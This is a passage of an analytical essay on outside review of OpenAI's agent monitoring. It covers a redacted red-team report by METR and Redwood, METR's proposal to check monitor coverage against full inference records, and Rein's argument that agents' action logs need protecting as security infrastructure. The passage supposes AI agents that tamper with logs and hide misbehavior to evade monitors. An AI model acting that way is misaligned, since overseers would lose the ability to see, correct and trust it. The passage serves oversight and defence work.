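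Outside reviewers help, but OpenAI sets the terms of their reviews. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that the reviewers could not independently disclose what had been removed, unlike in some earlier evaluations. METR had been able to say more about redactions after an earlier investigation of the July incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A company has good reason not to publish attacks that work against its monitor, but readers need to know whether the missing details would change the result.

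METR recommends that developers keep a record of all inference and compare it with the monitor's logs. The comparison would measure the monitor's coverage without relying on the monitor to detect its own gaps. OpenAI could publish the coverage figure without revealing how the monitor works, and stop training if the figure fell below a set minimum. An outside auditor would still have to check the records. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should protect the software that records agents' actions as critical security infrastructure, because logs are useful against a hostile agent only if the agent cannot alter them. Current models still leave plenty of evidence when they misbehave, so developers have some time to secure their logs before models become good at hiding that evidence.
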